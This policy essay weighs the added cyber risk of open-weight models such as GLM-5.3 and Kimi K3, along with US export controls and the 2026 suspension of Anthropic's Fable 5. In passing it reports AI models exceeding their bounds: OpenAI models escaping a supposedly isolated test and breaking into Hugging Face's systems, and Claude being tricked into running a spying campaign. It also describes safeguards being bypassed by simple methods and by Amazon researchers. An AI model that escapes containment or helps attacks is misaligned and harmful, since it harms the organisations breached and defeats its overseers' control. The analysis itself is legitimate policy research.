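Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the network attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models did so in six or seven. (The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's account of the same assessment.)

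Kimi K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps on the network. The added risk looks modest compared with GLM-5.2, but it is much larger compared with a world without open models.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders, it did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The agencies also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. This is a good way to measure ability, but a criminal choosing a model would compare Kimi K3 with the safeguarded versions available to the public. An open model could be more useful to that criminal even though it is less capable.

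TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published the weights. By then a Chinese rival was close to releasing a stronger model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, said it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August, three days early. OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2 in full, though that model could do far less damage.

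The most detailed findings on GLM-5.3 come from employees of a competitor, Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

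Fasano and colleagues also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against Claude. An 11-day delay can be worthwhile if the developer learns or fixes something, but Zhipu's delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, so its interpretation warrants some skepticism. Its numbers warrant less, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests. Others have reached similar conclusions. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. In October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers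 say* (2026).

In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* presented the opposing view that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to gain full control on any of the 41 flaws. That was reasonable for Kimi K3, but within weeks Anthropic's results showed that it did not hold for GLM-5.3.

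### The breaches in South Korea

News of the first attacks on banks in which officials suspected AI agents came out on 30 September. A week later, South Korea's president said there were signs that attackers had used AI agents in at least some of a series of break-ins at financial firms. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that the break-ins affected at least seven institutions and the personal data of at least 68,000 people. Two days later, Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, counted at least five lenders, so the number of institutions affected was uncertain.

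The evidence about which AI models the attacker used comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which published its findings on 7 October. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, explains that CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address and found files the attacker had left exposed there. The attacker had used ARTEX, an openly available Chinese program for testing a network's security, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as its main model, and had used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 for supplementary work. The attacker also asked Claude for help finding buyers for the stolen data. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

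These attacks make the threat hard to deny, but they are weaker evidence that open models add to it. The attacker used both open and closed models, and might have managed with closed ones alone. It would also help to know whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models privately or rented them from a company that could have closed the account. If the attacker rented them, open weights may not have made much difference. ARTEX may also have mattered more than any single model.

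South Korea's president said AI now let people hack easily without specialised skills, but CrowdStrike described an attacker who combined AI with traditional hacking and could therefore break into several firms in a short time. Hackers had already used closed models in a similar way. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude into doing most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. They add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as out-of-date systems.

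Open models could still add to the danger by being cheaper to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on security tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro could both solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro.

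### Open models as a defence

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. The company's staff had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agent had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading closed models for this, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

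The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. This meant they didn't have to send the stolen passwords and keys in the records to an outside service. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in promoting them, but in this case an open model helped it solve a specific and serious problem.

The company did not yet know which model had attacked it. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its own closed models had carried out the attack while it was testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. An open model helped to repair the damage.

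OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, The Record reported. With that access in advance, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2, so anyone applying the marginal-risk test should also consider the benefits, by asking what defenders could have done without the open model. A well-known technology company can probably arrange special access before an attack, but a small hospital or a regional bank may not know whom to ask, and may be unable to send its records to an outside service anyway. South Korean regulators are considering whether to relax rules that keep banks' internal networks separate, so that banks can use more AI in their defences. A model that runs inside the bank could offer some of the same protection without changing the rules.

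Open models also help people find flaws before attackers do. Zhipu said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Fasano and colleagues agree that the model's abilities can help defenders. But people aren't protected from a flaw until somebody fixes it and they install the fix, and an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open.

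Open models also help research, because outsiders can study their internals, which they usually cannot do with closed models. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research on DeepSeek's R1, and AISI says some of its own safety work depends on access to weights.

### How far behind are open models?

Defenders have more time to prepare if open models take longer to catch up with closed ones. To measure the lag, testers give an open model a set of tasks, find the closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two release dates. AISI did this with 70 short security tasks and with longer simulated attacks. It estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

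CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes a similar comparison for general ability. The last row of the table follows from Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3.

| Open model | Skill | Closed model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short security tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
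| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short security tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Building exploits | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |

The lag was longer for attacks that required a model to plan and keep going over many steps, though AISI considers this result weaker because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

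When AISI published its estimate, it was unsure whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 soon matched it, at least in building exploits.

A lag of only months can still mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 5 in every 41, while the best American models had averaged 20 out of 41 in the governments' July test. The comparison is rough because the testers may have given the models different tools and budgets, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 had caught up with April's best models when July's best were already succeeding several times as often. Measuring the lag by release dates also leaves out models that companies use internally and have not announced.

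How much the lag helps defenders depends on what they do with it. Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A four-month lag will not protect a hospital that takes six months to install an update.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

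One reason the lag is short may be *distillation*, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves the developer much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer needed to discover how to solve the problems.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models in January 2025. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its large R1 model. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained mainly by trial and error solved 47%.

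Distillation works less well for skills the collected answers do not cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to sound like ChatGPT and at first impressed human raters, but they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks missing from the examples.

The Decoder suggested in July that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at building exploits. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write attack code, which leaves a model distilled from them with few examples to learn from. If so, distillation shortens the lag less for the most dangerous skills than for everyday ones.

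GLM-5.3 does not fit this explanation as well. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Zhipu presumably had little chance to collect its answers. Yet within about four months, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Zhipu may have distilled other models, but it probably also had good training methods of its own. If so, an American company that stopped competitors from copying its answers would gain some time, though perhaps not much for the skills that worry security officials most.

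### Which of the three claims does this support?

The threat claim is now well supported for cyberattacks, since criminals and a state-sponsored group have both used AI to break into real organisations.

The claim that openly released models add danger is strongest for abusive images. For cyberattacks, it became more persuasive between July and October 2026, because GLM-5.3 gave everyone an ability that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders in April, and its safeguards were easy to remove. But nobody has publicly identified a serious attack that would have failed without open weights. The South Korean breaches, which involved a mixture of open and closed models, only slightly favour the claim. Suppose an attacker would be 60% likely to use such a mixture if openness added a lot of danger, and 40% likely if it added little. An official who had thought the two possibilities equally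 likely should then think it 60% likely that openness adds a lot of danger. The evidence is weaker still for biological weapons. In the laboratory trial with novices, access to AI did not clearly help, though newer models might.

It would help if investigators published, for each serious incident, which models the attacker used, whether the attacker ran them privately, and whether a closed service had refused to help first. These records would still be incomplete. CrowdStrike could name the models only because the attacker had left files exposed, and Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it from its own records. Investigators will therefore learn most about careless attackers, who may not be the most dangerous.

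None of this is direct evidence that restricting the publication of weights would reduce the danger. GLM-5.3's weights are already on computers around the world, so a restriction could affect only later models. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from closed models that had escaped a test. The strongest open models of the summer came from Chinese companies, which a British or American law on publishing weights would not bind.

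## What have restrictions on AI achieved, and at what cost?

American law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but the US government has tried to slow the spread of AI in other ways. It restricted the chips that developers need, then the weights of trained models, and in June 2026 the use of two models running on American computers.

### A rule that never took effect

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have preferential access to advanced chips, countries under arms embargoes would get almost none, and all others would face a cap on the computing power they could import. The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. This control covered only closed models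 trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download.

Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule two days earlier. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. The department promised a replacement but had not produced one by August 2026.

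Nobody can say whether the rule would have worked, because its main obligations never took effect. An assessment quoted by Brookings found that its provisions "appear optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years". If AI develops more slowly than that, foreign customers have time to find other suppliers, and the restriction loses much of its value. The 120 days between the rule's publication and the deadline were useful because they gave a new government time to cancel it before most companies had to reorganise their business.

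### What chip controls have slowed

The narrower controls on chips for China took effect in October 2022, and related limits on chipmaking machines came earlier. They have clearly slowed Chinese chipmaking. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first such machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's best process costs 40–50% more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, with about a third of the yield of working chips.

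In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compares the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei. In late 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire expected them to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, it would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The research group Epoch AI similarly calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much specialised memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

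The controls have had much less visible effect on Chinese models, the best of which were only four to seven months behind American ones in the summer of 2026. A shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC for Huawei before 2025, and C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that this grey market is growing faster than the system for policing it. Developers also adapted to weaker chips. DeepSeek, for example, optimised its January 2025 models for one that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls.

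A short lag does not prove that the controls failed, since Chinese models might have caught up completely if their developers could have bought any chip. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. But AI Frontiers mentions media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

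The chip shortage seems to matter most when a developer has to serve many users at once. DeepSeek limited access to its service in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips. A common criticism of the controls draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument, cited by the Internet Governance Project (2026), that countries gain power more by using a technology throughout their economies than by inventing it first. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are also more interested in using AI than in building artificial general intelligence. But if the controls mainly slow widespread use, Ding's argument partly supports them. The controls offer less protection against hackers, who need only enough chips to run one good model.

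The strongest criticism is that the restrictions made China more self-reliant. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point to OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. But its customers can easily compare prices, so they probably favour cheap models more than most users do. Asia Society also notes that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls began.

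According to the Internet Governance Project, the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. In December 2025 President Trump shortened the delay by allowing Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip. McGuire calculated that, until at least 2028, China could not produce as much computing power in a year as three million H200s would provide. McGuire also thought that China had refused weaker American chips only as a bargaining tactic. If so, Beijing should have welcomed the H200, but Graylin and Rosenwasser report that it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. That counts against McGuire's view, unless Beijing was holding out for something even better.

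### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to defend software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person anywhere in the world use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

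Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, took effect immediately and did not specify the security concern. Because the company had no quick way to check users' nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

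According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This was in effect a test of marginal risk, and it suggested that getting round the safeguards had added almost nothing to what people could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

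There may have been other reasons for the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, and that the order continued a quarrel over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that a government can use such restrictions as political leverage over companies. Tech Policy Press adds a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That would be a much better reason for alarm, although closing the group's account would have been a more targeted response than banning all foreigners. Outsiders cannot determine why the government issued the order because it has not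 published the letter.

The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

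Supporters of the order can count those changes as achievements. But government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so the promise of access extended an existing arrangement. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA calls the ban "irrelevant" and a false alarm. He overstates his case when he says there were no real examples of harm from AI, since Anthropic had disclosed the Claude-run spying campaign seven months earlier. His argument that the ban did little about such attacks is stronger.

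On the published evidence, the directive looks like an overreaction. Anthropic said on the day it arrived that other public models could find the same flaws, and officials could probably have checked this in a day or two before acting.

### What allies and customers did next

The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. A British MP, quoted by IAPP, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies were testing. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported similar alarm in Canada and the Netherlands.

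Competitors used the order to market their own models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day later and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as the market's response to the order. Zhipu could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order did not prompt its development, but it did give Zhipu a good sales argument.

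In the short run, the harm to foreign customers was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5 and open models could do most of the same work, except some cyber defence tasks. But if customers could find a substitute that easily, attackers could too, so the order's benefit was also small.

The larger cost may be lost trust, but it is too early to measure that. Several European governments and the EU joined an American-led agreement on AI supply chains in late June, while the restrictions were still in force, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU also kept negotiating for access to Mythos. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading figures called the restrictions an own goal, but that European and American security specialists still trusted each other.

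Even so, allies have reason to plan for another cut-off. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, which took many years to build. An early sign that the same is happening with AI would be European governments requiring suppliers to have a non-American model ready as a replacement.

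### The dispute over Chinese open models

The November 2026 report by two House chairmen concerns the opposite problem, American dependence on foreign models. Their committees began investigating in April and obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
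- They choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance, and no American open model competes on both price and quality.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the abilities of American models.
- Beijing spreads open models deliberately to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for them.
- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

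The chairmen recommend building American alternatives, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit copying and agreeing lasting rules with allies. As Smalley reported in November, they also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The report combines three dangers that need different remedies. A company may come to depend on a supplier that later raises its prices or withdraws its newest models. A model may have hidden flaws that harm the company using it. A criminal may use the model to attack somebody else. Limits on what American agencies and power companies can buy would reduce the first two dangers, but not the third. The chairmen call the South Korean bank breaches "an early warning", yet the attacker could have done the same even if every American company had refused to use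 DeepSeek. The breaches are a reason to strengthen defences, but only a weak reason to restrict which models Airbnb uses.

Advocates of openness see protectionism in proposals like these, and they have some grounds for this in the report. Its foreword includes a complaint about a foreign technology offered at a price that American competitors cannot match. But the chairmen want American companies to release more open models, so they do not oppose openness as such. A protectionist motive also would not make their evidence about hacking false.

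The other common reply is that the US government is repeating the mistake it made with encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski note that people can copy open weights at almost no cost, as they could the encryption software of the 1990s. The comparison is a strong argument against recalling models people have already downloaded. It is weaker against limits on government purchases, since federal agencies have to follow their own buying rules, whereas criminals could ignore the Clipper chip. It is also weaker for future models, because training a leading AI model takes chips that only a few companies can afford, while Philip Zimmermann could write an encryption program largely alone.

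Most of those involved have something to gain, not only Anthropic and Hugging Face. OpenAI also sells closed models, and the committees consulted leading AI developers. On the other side, Airbnb and DoorDash save money by using Chinese open models. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue from China before the chip controls, so its claims that restrictions do not work would deserve as much skepticism as any exporter's. Politicians also benefit from appearing tough on China, especially when others bear the cost.

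### What a few months are worth

Even a successful restriction on AI usually achieves only a delay, so the action threshold depends on how much harm the delay prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that a government could delay the publication of a powerful open model by four months, that the delay would cost society $2 billion in lost use and research, and that the model might set off a wave of attacks costing $100 billion. The threshold is then $2 billion divided by the part of the $100 billion loss that the delay would prevent.

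| What defenders do in the four months | Share of the loss prevented | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix many serious flaws | 40% | 5% |
| Find many flaws but install few of the fixes | 4% | 50% |
| Nothing | 1.6% | Over 100% |

In the last row, the attacks still come and do the same damage, only four months later. The 1.6% is the benefit of postponing a loss by that long if people value the future at 5% less each year. No evidence about the attackers' intentions could justify the delay in that case, because the threshold exceeds 100%. (A steady harm such as fraud is different, since a delay may spare people four months of it even if nobody prepares.)

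The best case also assumes that the delay lasts and that defenders have the tools to use it. If there were an even chance that another company would immediately publish an equally capable model, the share prevented would fall from 40% to 20% and the threshold would double to 10%. If the restriction also kept the best models from half of the defenders, the threshold could double again to 20%. The June directive had both problems, because rival models were already available and the order took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it to find flaws.

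An official who wants a delay should therefore plan the repairs along with it, by deciding who will look for flaws, who will pay small hospitals and banks to install the fixes, and how to tell when enough of them have done so. If nobody has agreed to do this work, the official should assume that the share prevented will be closer to 4% than to 40%.

### Which measures can be undone?

When the evidence is uncertain, a measure that officials can easily reverse is worth more than an equally effective one that they cannot.

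| Measure | How easily can it be undone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Very easily: the release goes ahead after the tests | Companies may refuse, and foreign ones may be out of reach |
| Staged or vetted access | Easily, as long as the weights stay private | Leaves out defenders whom nobody thinks to invite |
| Removing cyberattack material from training | With difficulty by the developer, more easily by anyone who trains an open model further | Removes only part of the skill |
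| Procurement limits | Fairly easily, though replacing a model can take months | Do not affect criminals |

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary form of the first measure. Developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before its release, according to Compliance Week. A 30-day delay is a small drawback if the tests find something, but it is about a quarter of a four-month lead over competitors. Testing also gives officials a chance to compare a model with older ones, which they apparently did not do in June.

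Moonshot tried the third measure with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to the model that the British and American institutes had tested in July. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled the failure rate, but the score was still far above the previous model's 33%. Most of the improvement evidently came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. The weights became public on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skill back in. Still, Moonshot competes on test scores, and its willingness to accept a lower one suggests that it takes the danger seriously.

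Any of these measures can also have an expiry date. For the June directive, a ten-day limit might have allowed enough time to compare Fable 5 with older models. An expiry date works badly if renewal becomes automatic, so the order should specify what evidence would justify an extension.

### Withholding a discovery about cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to finish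 their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The case for withholding is unusually good here because a repair is known and people need time to install it, so a delay could prevent a large share of the harm. Officials can also check the claim without making the method public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

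But secrecy also does harm. A bank that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot decide which systems to replace first, and may spend money on the wrong ones. Bloomingbit reported that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply, although the Financial Times had reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies could reduce this harm by privately telling the people who maintain important systems which algorithms are affected.

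The secret may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can. Suppose three more laboratories find them before most organisations have switched, and each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all three keep quiet is 51% (0.8³). A hostile government that found the weaknesses would also keep quiet, to use them, so silence from other laboratories would not show that the public was safe.

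### When the most optimistic developer decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group and is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefits.

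Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to build it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 19% with two such developers, 65% with ten and 88% with 20. So the danger grows as more developers become able to build the model, even if none becomes more careless. The release of GLM-5.3 had this structure, since Anthropic had limited a comparable model to selected defenders but could not stop Zhipu from publishing its own. Zhipu was not necessarily wrong, because the most optimistic person in a group is sometimes the only one who is right.

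The usual remedy is for developers to compare their evidence and act only if most of them agree. If six of the ten had to favour publication, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1 in 6,000. That figure holds only if their judgements are independent. Companies may also be reluctant to share evidence with competitors, and competition law may limit what they can agree to.

The same arithmetic applies to officials who can block a release. If any of ten agencies can stop a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one will stop it is 65%. In June one department acted on a report about one technique, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model. Requiring a second agency to confirm the evidence within a few days would make such mistakes less likely, but would slow the response to a real emergency.

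Governments could also agree on *preset triggers*, rules that impose a restriction automatically when a certain event occurs, so that officials would not have to argue about the threshold during a crisis. It is hard to choose an event that comes early enough. If the trigger is a dangerous ability in an open model that people can already download, the restriction cannot stop that model from spreading. A trigger based on a confirmed attack would come even later, and might never go off, because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

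A better signal is the first closed model with the ability, since open models have tended to follow. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 was public by the end of August. If a government needed six months to put a restriction into force, one triggered in April would have begun in October, after anyone who wanted the weights had downloaded them. To act in time, the government would have to set the trigger at a weaker ability, which would cause more false alarms. These would do less damage if the government first required testing and paid for repairs, and limited publication only if the tests showed a need for it.
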